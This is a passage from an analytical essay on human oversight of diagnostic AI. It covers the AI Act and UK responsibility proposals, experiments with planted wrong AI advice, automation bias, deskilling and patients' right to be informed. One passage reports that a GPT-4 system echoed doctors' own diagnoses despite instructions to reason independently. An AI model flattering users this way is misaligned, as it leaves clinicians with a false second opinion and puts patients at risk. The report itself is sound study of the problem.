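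Shojaei and colleagues point out that "oversight" could mean verifying the software's outputs or ensuring that the system works properly. If it means verifying outputs, a radiologist must read every cleared scan, and the software no longer saves that work. If it means checking the system, staff review logs and samples, and nobody looks at most of the cleared scans. Article 14 partly supports both readings. Overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation, which they can do from logs. They must also be able to reverse an output "in any particular situation", and it is hard to see how anyone could reverse the output for a scan they never open.

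Shojaei and colleagues prefer to check the system, provided it has performed about as well as expert radiologists. They suggest that radiologists reread a random sample of the cleared scans. Scanner operators would flag poor images, and urologists and pathologists would report cancers found later. The hospital's records would show the AI's output, whether someone overrode it, and a brief reason.

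A single hospital may reread too few scans to find the cancers its software misses. Suppose the software clears 1,000 scans in a year and ten of those patients have a significant cancer. If radiologists reread a random tenth of the scans, there is about a one-in-three chance that the sample contains none of the ten, and the hospital could easily conclude that the software was safe. The manufacturer can combine results from many hospitals, which is a good reason to give each hospital a duty to send its results and the manufacturer a duty to collect them.

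Sampling, like the monthly rereading of X-ray reports, leaves out most of this year's patients, but it can lead a hospital to switch off failing software before next year's patients arrive. A hospital that adopts sampling has decided to accept a few missed cancers in exchange for faster care elsewhere. That may be right, since radiologists miss cancers too, but the hospital's managers should make the decision openly, because no clinician makes it when reading a scan.

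### Shared responsibility in the UK

The AI Act does not bind hospitals in England. The UK's proposals come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the medicines and devices regulator set up in September 2025. The commission is an advisory group with no statutory powers, according to its *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings*. It published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September 2026.

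The Commission proposes a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct responsibilities. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and providers to record both sides' risk controls and commitments, so that frontline staff don't carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Commission also recommends that the health departments produce a toolbox to help hospitals assess whether they are ready to use a particular product, and bring organisations together to make sure that patients can get redress after poor care. It recommends fines for manufacturers that break the law.

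The contract is the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can read who agreed to monitor for drift. But contracts can also create a liability sink. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026), Medical Protection told an Irish consultation that AI suppliers sometimes insert clauses limiting or excluding their responsibility for how their systems perform. A small hospital negotiating with a large company may have to accept such terms unless a regulator forbids them. The readiness toolbox has a different weakness, which is that hospitals would be assessing themselves.

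Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks, and agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes its complaint that the Commission makes no specific recommendations on product liability law. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, someone harmed by a defective product can claim against its producer without proving negligence. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* explains that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. A patient harmed by faulty X-ray software would then have to prove that someone was negligent, and the radiologist who signed the report is the easiest person to identify.

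The complaint is self-interested but points to a real gap. A fine punishes the manufacturer, but it doesn't give the patient a claim against the manufacturer or reduce the claim against the doctor. According to the Commission's page, the government will respond separately on how to take the recommendations forward, but the page gives no date.

### Whether anyone is left to answer

The main objection to sharing responsibility is that each party can blame another. Suppose X-ray software misses a tumour. The manufacturer says the hospital used an unsuitable scanner. The hospital says it followed the instructions and assigned a trained radiologist. The radiologist says the software has been getting worse for months and the hospital should have noticed. All three may be partly right, and the patient may spend years finding out who owes compensation and how much.

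*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, found that participants thought responsibility remained when AI entered their work but was harder to locate among clinicians, hospitals, developers and regulators. Interviews can't show whether courts or regulators would find it equally hard to locate. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, contains the same tension, describing the management of AI safety as "not the responsibility of any one organisation" while also calling for clear lines of accountability.

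Both are possible if the parties divide the tasks so that each task belongs to only one of them. A duty that reads "The hospital and the manufacturer monitor for drift" could leave each waiting for the other. It would be clear who had failed if the duty instead read "The manufacturer sends monthly error rates by the fifth, and the head of imaging suspends the software within a day if misses have doubled". *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that patients and clinicians should be able to identify who remains answerable for an important AI-assisted decision, ask for a human to reconsider it and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. The hospital could provide that remedy by compensating the patient first and then recovering the money from whoever broke their duty. The patient would then deal with one organisation and stay out of the dispute over scanners and updates.

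Another objection is that clinicians may take less care if the hospital bears the consequences. They are often the last people who can catch an error before it reaches the patient, and they control how they read a film once the hospital has given them the training, time and authority to do it well. The argument from control therefore leaves that part of the duty with them. If the radiologist who signed after three seconds had 80 films in the session, the failure is mainly the radiologist's. If the list had 400, which leaves 36 seconds for each, the hospital should have to explain the list before anyone judges the radiologist.

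## Whether a clinician's review catches the AI's errors

A radiologist with 80 films in a session has time to examine each one, but may still miss the software's mistakes. A duty to review the output protects patients only if reviewers notice most of the errors that matter. Researchers usually test this by giving clinicians cases with a known diagnosis, attaching wrong AI advice to some of them, and counting how often the clinicians follow it.

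### Experiments with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written case histories. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each patient, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

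Examiners who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave an average score of 84.9% to doctors who got correct advice on all six vignettes and 73.3% to those who got flawed advice on three of them. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages appear to cover all six vignettes, so the drop on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

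The trial had no group working without AI. A doctor who ignored the wrong advice and reasoned alone would still tend to score below a doctor who was shown the right answer. The trial therefore shows that doctors score worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how much worse they score than they would with no advice.

A small experiment on chest X-rays did include that comparison. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 films four times, at least a month apart, once without AI and three times with results they believed came from real AI products. Half the films showed lung cancer. The sham AI called four of the cancers normal and eight healthy films abnormal. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis covers five because one realized the AI results were fake.

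Two larger experiments date from the same year. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. The AI's suggested category was right for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. In the other, Jabbour and colleagues showed 572 clinicians nine vignettes of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some vignettes came with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

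| Experiment | What it measured | Comparison | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% (correct advice throughout) | 76.1% (wrong advice on half the cases) |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Cancers missed | 2.7% (no AI) | 20.7% to 33.0% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Healthy patients sent for a CT | 51.4% (no AI) | 80.5% to 86.0% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced readers | Mammograms rated correctly | 79.7% (correct advice) | 19.8% |
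| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced readers | Mammograms rated correctly | 82.3% (correct advice) | 45.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Correct diagnoses | 73.0% (no AI) | 61.7% |

In every experiment, wrong advice harmed clinicians' performance, but they also resisted some of it. The effect varies too much for a single figure to describe how well review works. The two experiments with the most dramatic numbers also have clear weaknesses. Bernstein's figures for missed cancers come from five readers and four films, or only 20 readings per session. Even without AI, those radiologists sent half of the eight healthy patients for a CT, which no hospital could afford, so they were probably not reading as they do at work. Dratsch's radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion, so that experiment, like Qazi's trial, has no unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence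 of humanness* reports a simulation in which wrong advice again pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below their unaided level, so at least the direction of the effect seems secure.

The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. As products improve, clinicians may defer to them more and catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. In a 2023 study, 30 readers looked at 120 chest X-rays without AI and then again with it, some using a well-trained AI and others a weaker version. *AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the readers deferred more readily to the better one, which is partly sensible because it was more reliable.

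### When the clinician and the AI make the same mistake

Review can also fail when the clinician is already wrong and the AI agrees, which Rikard Rosenbacke, a researcher at Copenhagen Business School, calls false confirmation. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who favour professional judgement over lists of principles, write that his work "demonstrated empirically" that false confirmation affects an estimated 5% to 30% of clinical decisions.

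Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, calculates the range by multiplying the AI's error rate by the doctor's. If each is wrong for 20% of patients, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong for 4%. Rosenbacke repeats this for many levels of accuracy and concludes that realistic levels would give a result between 5% and 30%.

The upper end of 30% looks too high even on these assumptions. In the reviews that Rosenbacke cites, the least accurate AI was right 55% of the time and the least accurate doctors 53%. Multiplying their error rates, 45% and 47%, gives 21%. To reach 30%, the AI would have to be right only 50% of the time and the doctor 40%, for example.

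Rosenbacke also ran an experiment in which 11 doctors considered ten patients with possible recurrent ear infections. They made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's, first without and then with an explanation. Doctor and AI were both wrong in 22% of the diagnoses, but Rosenbacke had set the AI to be wrong 40% of the time, so this doesn't show how often both would be wrong in a clinic. The doctors questioned a shared wrong answer only once in 48 cases. The experiment had too few doctors and patients for that to be a reliable rate, but it is a reason for concern.

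The multiplication is also wrong in the opposite direction, because it treats the errors as unrelated, and a case that is hard for a doctor is often hard for software too. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, give the counts needed to check this. In their study, 109 doctors made 1,508 diagnoses of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless mole, first alone and at least two weeks later with AI advice. The doctors alone were wrong in 34% of cases and the AI in 20%. Multiplying these rates predicts that both would be wrong in 6.6% of cases, but both were wrong in 9.9%.

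In a study of real colonoscopies that Baydili and colleagues describe, experienced endoscopists judged the type of a polyp correctly 75.2% of the time and the software 71.6%. When the two agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been right about 88% of the time when they agreed. A doctor who treats the software's agreement as an independent second opinion will therefore be too confident.

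In LungIMPACT, a radiology trial, the software and the radiology report both called the film normal for 33 people with lung cancer, though some of those tumours were probably invisible on the film. These people were about one in 17 of those with cancer, but their films were a tiny fraction of all the films, so a percentage of "clinical decisions" is a poor way to describe the problem.

In the invented X-ray hospital, a rule requiring a second reader when the radiologist and the software disagree would not help these 33 people. A hospital can find such errors only by rereading some films on which the two agree, or by tracing cancers that turn up later.

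### What reduces the errors

Explanations are the remedy regulators and ethicists ask for most often. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a scan and a short description. Some worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Any errors in the advice were GPT-4's own. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

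Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong answer 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only the diagnosis, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have made them more suspicious. GPT-4 was also right about one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning no longer made a significant difference when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time.

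Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations for image software in 2023, using heat maps that showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model. The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 points, and the maps restored only about 2 of them, a difference that could be due to chance. There may be other reasons to require explanations, such as helping a doctor talk to a patient, but the evidence that they protect against wrong output is too weak to justify a duty.

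There is less evidence for training than its popularity suggests. The doctors in Qazi's trial had all taken the course, and wrong advice still misled them. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also recruited only people with training. Because neither trial included untrained doctors, neither can show what a course adds. Warnings are cheaper than training, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that they reduce the bias people pick up from a biased AI. It also says that research can't yet show clearly when people rely on AI appropriately. A hospital has good reasons to train its staff, but it shouldn't treat a training certificate as evidence that they will catch errors.

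Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists in one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. With the results on file, the radiologists raised false alarms on 86.0% of the healthy films that the AI had wrongly flagged, compared with 80.5% when they expected deletion. They also missed more cancers (33.0% against 26.7%), though that difference could be chance. They probably deferred to the AI more because contradicting it feels riskier when a lawyer could later find out.

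This raises a concern about the X-ray hospital's rules, which require the reporting system to log everything. But the radiologists in Bernstein's study knew only that the AI's answer would be kept. A radiologist who has also saved an independent finding might feel better protected, or more exposed if that finding turns out wrong, and it would take a study to find out which.

Bernstein and colleagues also tested drawing a box around the area that the AI flagged as suspicious. The radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had called normal when boxes were used, compared with 33.0% when they weren't. The films showing those cancers had no box, and the researchers guess that boxes on other films saved effort that the radiologists could then put into films without one. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

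### Reading first

The recording rule in the X-ray hospital relies on the idea that clinicians do better if they reach their own view before seeing the AI's. The best recent test of this is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group of 27 saw the model's answer before giving their own. The other 43 wrote down their own answer first and could then revise it.

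Doctors scored 75% before getting help from the model. Those who wrote their own answer first rose to 82% after seeing the model's, and those who saw the model's answer first scored 85%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

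This is weak evidence against reading first, because the researchers hadn't planted any errors and the model alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. With a model that good, anything that makes doctors follow it more closely will raise their scores. The trial measured how much reading first lowers doctors' scores when the AI is right, but any benefit would come when the AI is wrong.

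It also showed that when doctors answered first and pasted their answers into the chat, the model tended to echo them despite instructions to work independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the model did. A rule for chatbots should therefore have the doctor save a diagnosis somewhere the model can't see it. X-ray software doesn't have this problem because it analyzes only the film.

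Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can't do much about false confirmation, because a doctor who starts out wrong and then sees the AI agree has no reason to look again. The doctors in Rosenbacke's study always diagnosed first and still accepted almost every mistake they shared with the AI.

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes another study in which people acting as jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible. Reading twice may therefore protect the radiologist in court. When asked whether it also protects the patient, Bernstein said more research is needed. The burden of the recording rule is small enough to make it a reasonable bet, but there is not yet enough evidence for a regulator to make it compulsory.

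### Showing when to be suspicious

The most promising remedy so far is to tell doctors which outputs to distrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic light for each case. The light showed the average rating that three language models from different families had given the recommendation.

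The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. They got the test result and the traffic light together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The improvement probably came from the light, since a doctor can't work out from a single accuracy figure which three recommendations are wrong.

The traffic-light warning may help less in practice than it did in the study, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three rating models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. Models that learn from similar data may well share their natural mistakes, and would then give a wrong recommendation a green light. Even so, a per-case warning deserves to become a duty more than any other remedy does. The duty would fall on the manufacturer or the hospital, since a doctor can't add a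 traffic light to the screen. An inspector could check both that the light is there and how often it is right.

### When the AI is more accurate than the clinician

Having clinicians review an AI's output assumes that they can improve on it. In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors diagnosed vignettes with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, yet doctors who had access to it did little better than those who didn't.

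Everett and colleagues redesigned the system to fix this and largely succeeded. On the same vignettes, doctors who used it gained 7 to 10 points, but they still didn't beat the model alone, which averaged 87%. After seeing the model's analysis, doctors made better decisions than before in 52 cases and worse ones in 12.

Later models have widened the gap on difficult cases. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. Such comparisons somewhat overstate the AI's ability, because someone else has already questioned the patient, chosen the tests and written up what matters.

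In the melanoma study, doctors were right 66% of the time alone and 73% of the time when they made the final diagnosis with the AI's advice. The AI alone was right 80% of the time. When doctors disagreed with the AI and kept their own diagnosis, they were right in 82 cases and wrong in 160. Their overrides made diagnoses less accurate on average, so a hospital can't assume that more overrides mean better oversight.

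The 15 best doctors are an exception. They made 26 errors alone and 38 with the AI, which suggests that the AI led them to abandon correct diagnoses. Part of this increase probably reflects good luck in the first round, because Wies and colleagues picked these doctors for their high scores in that round. Doctors also changed their minds for no visible reason. In 58 of the 853 cases (7%) where doctor and AI had both been right, the doctor later switched to the wrong answer. But when the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis, doctors gave it up 44% of the time, so the AI must have caused most of those changes.

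Whether the clinician or the AI should prevail may depend on the kind of disagreement. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* gives a hypothetical example from the radiologist Curtis Langlotz, in which AI detects 95% of the nodules on chest CTs and radiologists detect 90%. If their misses are unrelated, a report that includes everything either one finds will contain 99.5% of the nodules. If the radiologist vetoes everything that only the AI found, the report will contain 90%, the same as without the AI.

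In practice, radiologists and the AI miss some of the same findings, and including every finding would send many healthy people for further scans. Still, the example supports letting radiologists add findings freely but having someone else look before they dismiss one of the AI's. The X-ray hospital's narrower rule does this by requiring a second reader when the software marks something and the radiologist sees nothing.

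### Results from real patients

Every detail in a vignette was chosen for a reason, and the doctor knows that someone is marking the answers. In practice, doctors have to find out what is relevant, often between interruptions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a little closer to practice because the AI's suggestions appear while the doctor is still questioning a simulated patient. It also reports a sign of overreliance.

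Hospital trials measure whether patients do better with the whole arrangement of software and staff. The largest in breast screening is MASAI, in Sweden, with nearly 106,000 women. Software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Kristina Lång's group published the main results in The Lancet in January 2026. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 under the usual reading by two radiologists. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial's aim was to show that the AI arrangement was no worse. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and the share of healthy women given the all-clear was the same.

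MASAI's result is much stronger evidence about patients than any vignette study, and it counts against concluding from Dratsch's numbers that AI makes mammography dangerous. But it doesn't show that the radiologists caught the software's errors. They may have caught many, or the software may have made too few for it to matter much whether they did. A hospital with a different product or less practised radiologists can't tell from MASAI whether its own reviewers would catch the AI's errors.

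Good results at one hospital also tend to shrink elsewhere. In a single-centre trial that Baydili and colleagues describe, AI cut the share of stomach tumours that endoscopists missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 people at 24 hospitals found tumours in 1.42% of patients examined with AI and 1.25% of those examined without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Loss of skill

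A reviewer who relies on AI for years may become worse at the task, and therefore worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, then used it on some days but not others. The study covered only colonoscopies done without AI. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

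A fall of 6 points is large, and these were experienced endoscopists. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never got the AI. The patients before and after were different people, and anything else that changed that winter, such as the workload, could have contributed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The endoscopists may have lost concentration rather than ability, if they had got used to a screen that alerted them and looked less carefully on the days when it didn't.

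The two explanations call for different duties. If skill fades, the hospital should schedule regular work without AI and test people on it, and the X-ray hospital's two rehearsals a year would probably be too few. If attention lapses when the AI is off, the switching is the hazard, and the hospital should turn the AI on and off as rarely as possible. A study that followed endoscopists for several years, with some centres starting the AI later than others, could distinguish between the two explanations. Until such a study is done, it makes sense for hospitals to track how their staff perform without AI, but nobody can say how much practice without AI is enough.

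### The trial that would settle it

Nobody has tested in a working hospital whether clinicians catch more AI errors when they read the image before seeing the AI's output. Waiting for errors to occur would take far too long. In LungIMPACT, the software classed a cancer as normal about once in every 1,700 films, and radiologists reported something abnormal on 40% of those misclassified films. Detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% would require roughly 400 such errors, or about 680,000 films, under each way of working.

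Researchers could make the trial manageable by planting old chest X-rays with known outcomes, including some that the software had misread, in radiologists' ordinary lists. The radiologists would know that some films were planted but not which ones, and the reporting system would keep the results out of patients' files. Each day, the system would be randomly set to hide the AI's output until the radiologist had saved a finding, show it beside the film, or provide no AI output at all. Fifty radiologists who each read eight of the software's errors under each arrangement would supply the 400, though the researchers should add some more because one person's readings tend to resemble each other.

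The trial would also have to include films on which the software was right, and count how often radiologists wrongly dismissed its findings. Suppose the software finds nine cancers in ten, and reading first raises the share of its misses that radiologists catch by 10 points. Radiologists would then catch one more cancer in every 100. But if reading first also made them more attached to their own view, so that they dismissed another 2% of the cancers the software had correctly marked, they would miss nearly two others in every 100, and the hospital should drop the rule.

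## What patients must be told and may refuse

Even a careful radiologist sometimes follows the software into a mistake, and the harm falls on a patient who may not know that the hospital uses software at all. Respect for that patient's autonomy could require any of four acts:

- telling patients that the clinic uses AI
- explaining what part the AI played in their diagnosis and how often it is wrong
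- offering them a diagnosis without AI
- having a clinician look again when they ask

A hospital can tell patients that it uses AI in one line of a letter, but diagnosing them without AI may require a radiologist it doesn't have. In the PEG-AI pilot survey, telling patients that AI is in use also had more support than asking for their consent.

### What a reasonable patient would want to know

The main legal test in the UK comes from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her baby was likely to be large. Women with diabetes have a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because serious harm to the baby was unlikely and she thought women told about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and Montgomery's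 son has severe disabilities as a result.

The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, and may treat a patient who urgently needs care and can't decide.

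Other countries have similar tests. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), Australia's High Court held that an eye surgeon should have mentioned a risk of about one in 14,000, because the patient had made clear how much she feared for her good eye. In the United States, some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others require them to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

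In the invented X-ray hospital, the software could harm a patient by classing a film that shows a tumour as normal, so that it waits behind other films. In the LungIMPACT trial this happened with about one film in 1,700. Under *Rogers*, a rare risk can still be material. But a radiologist still reads every film, and faster reports didn't measurably speed up diagnosis in the trial. A patient might be curious about the software without it affecting any decision, so *Montgomery* probably doesn't require clinicians to discuss it.

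If the hospital used the same software as a filter, the answer would probably change. Patients would then get the all-clear from software alone, and most people would presumably care about that.

*Montgomery* is still a weak basis for a general duty to mention AI. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors need only mention the alternatives they consider reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion would support that judgment. If radiologists think that reading without the software is worse, they don't have to offer it. A patient who sues must also show that the silence caused the harm, which would usually mean proving that they would have refused the software and that a radiologist working without it would have found the tumour. Very few patients could prove both, so an enforceable duty has to come from a statute, a regulator or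 the hospital itself.

### Telling everyone, or only those with a choice

Doctors already use plenty of software they never mention to patients, such as programs that interpret heart tracings. Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu, writing in JAMA in 2025, therefore want hospitals to decide tool by tool whether to tell patients, based on how likely an error is to reach the patient and do harm, and whether the patient could do anything with the information. If the risk is low and the patient has no choice to make, telling the patient achieves little and may cause worry.

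Talking with patients also takes a lot of staff time. In a department that does 480 chest X-rays a day, one minute with each patient adds up to eight hours, a full day's work for a radiographer.

If a hospital must notify patients only when it offers them a choice, it could avoid that duty by denying them the right to a reading without software.

Patients can also use the information in ways the clinic has not planned for. Someone with a "normal" result and a persistent cough might return to the doctor sooner after learning that no human had read the film. Someone whose cancer was missed could ask what the software had found. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to refuse AI diagnosis for three kinds of reason: the doctor's role in helping them act on their own values, the bias and opacity of the systems, and concern about AI's long-term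 effects on health care. A patient with the last concern may care a great deal whether AI is used, even if the software is perfectly safe, and the radiographer cannot tell which patients have that concern.

Experiments suggest that disclosure changes how people respond. In a 2024 paper in Nature Medicine, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only the label describing its source. People who thought AI was involved rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, even when the label said a doctor was involved too. In a 2023 experiment by Christopher Robertson and colleagues, about 2,500 Americans imagined choosing between a human specialist and an AI clinic, and 53% chose the specialist. More chose the AI when the family doctor in the scenario told them it was more accurate. Both experiments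 used hypothetical scenarios, so they can't show how many real patients would refuse diagnostic AI.

Hospitals shouldn't keep quiet about the AI just because these results suggest that patients who hear about it may reject good advice. If a fact would change what patients decide, that is evidence that the fact is material. Montgomery's obstetrician reasoned in much the same way as such a hospital would, about caesareans, and the Supreme Court didn't accept it. Robertson's result shows that a hospital could steer patients through its wording, so any claim about accuracy in a notice should come with its source.

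The arguments about cost and worry apply mainly to conversations with patients. They are much weaker against giving every patient a few printed sentences and having a conversation only when the AI's role could affect the patient's decision.

### Laws that already require a notice

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics to label messages about a patient's health that generative AI writes or speaks, and to explain how to reach a person. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gives patients a right to know that AI is in use and leaves medical decisions to doctors. Article L4001-3 of France's public health code, added by a 2021 bioethics law, covers medical devices whose algorithms learned from very large datasets. The table sets out the three provisions as enacted.

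| Part | California | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person bound | The clinic, hospital or doctor's office | Nobody named | The professional who decides to use the device |
| Trigger | An AI-generated message about the patient's health | Use of AI | Use of the device for prevention, diagnosis or care |
| Act | Label the message; explain how to contact a person | Inform the patient | Make sure the patient knows of it and, where relevant, of the resulting interpretation |
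| Time limit | Start of a letter; throughout a chat; start and end of a call | None | None |
| Exceptions | A licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message | None | None |
| Evidence | The message itself | None named | None named |
| Consequence of breach | Action by the bodies that license clinics and doctors | None of its own | None of its own |

California's duty is the easiest to check, since an inspector can open a message and look for the label, but it is also the narrowest. Software that marks tumours on X-rays doesn't generate messages, so AB 3030 would not require the X-ray hospital to tell its patients anything unless it also used a chatbot to draft their result letters.

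The exception for reviewed messages makes sense because a doctor who reads and approves a draft has adopted it as their own. It also gives clinics a reason to have someone read what the chatbot wrote. But "read and reviewed" is no more precise than "oversee". A doctor could approve forty letters in two minutes, and all of them would go out without the label or the instructions for reaching a person, so the patients wouldn't learn that they might want to check the contents. The exception would be safer if it applied only when the system had logged who opened each message and for how long.

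Italy's provision is the broadest and the hardest to enforce. A poster in the waiting room might or might not satisfy it, and a patient who saw no poster wouldn't know whom to blame. The French provision binds the clinician who "decides to use" the software, but no clinician in the X-ray hospital does that in any ordinary sense. The managers bought the software, and it marks each film before the radiologist opens it. The family doctor only asked for an X-ray, and the radiographer only took one.

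The EU AI Act also includes a duty to inform people, but it does not cover most diagnostic software. The duty applies to high-risk systems on a particular list in the Act, which includes software for sorting emergency patients. Medical devices generally count as high-risk under a different provision. A patient could therefore have a right under the Act to be told about the software that ranked them in the emergency department, but not about the software that examined their X-ray.

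The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has recommended a new "expectation to be informed", according to MHRA's press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The press release describes a "proportionate approach" to keeping patients informed as AI becomes more common in the NHS, but doesn't specify who must inform them, when, or how. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), so someone will have to settle these details. "Expectation" is a poor word to start from, because it describes the patient's state of mind and doesn't give anyone a duty to inform them.

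The Commission also recommends that the public be able to search for safety information about specific AI devices, including reports of harm. Patients could use such a service only if they knew which device had been used to examine them, so the notice should name the product.

### What patients say they want

Most of the polling concerns AI scribes, which don't usually diagnose anything. Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, looked into scribes after people complained of errors in their records, according to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools* reports that YouGov polled 4,039 adults for Healthwatch, and 81% wanted health professionals to seek explicit consent before using a scribe. NHS guidance only requires services to make people aware of scribes, not to ask permission, according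 to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*. Yet most people still seem unaware, since 89% didn't know whether a scribe had been used in an NHS appointment in the past year.

King's College London asked people about four possible uses of AI in the NHS. Depending on the use, 58% to 63% thought they should be told in advance and be able to opt out. Fewer people wanted this than wanted explicit consent, which is odd because an opt-out requires less of the NHS. The two surveys covered different uses and used different wording, which probably explains the gap. It also means that neither survey reliably measures how many patients would insist on a choice about their X-ray. Neither survey required people to accept a longer wait in exchange for being asked.

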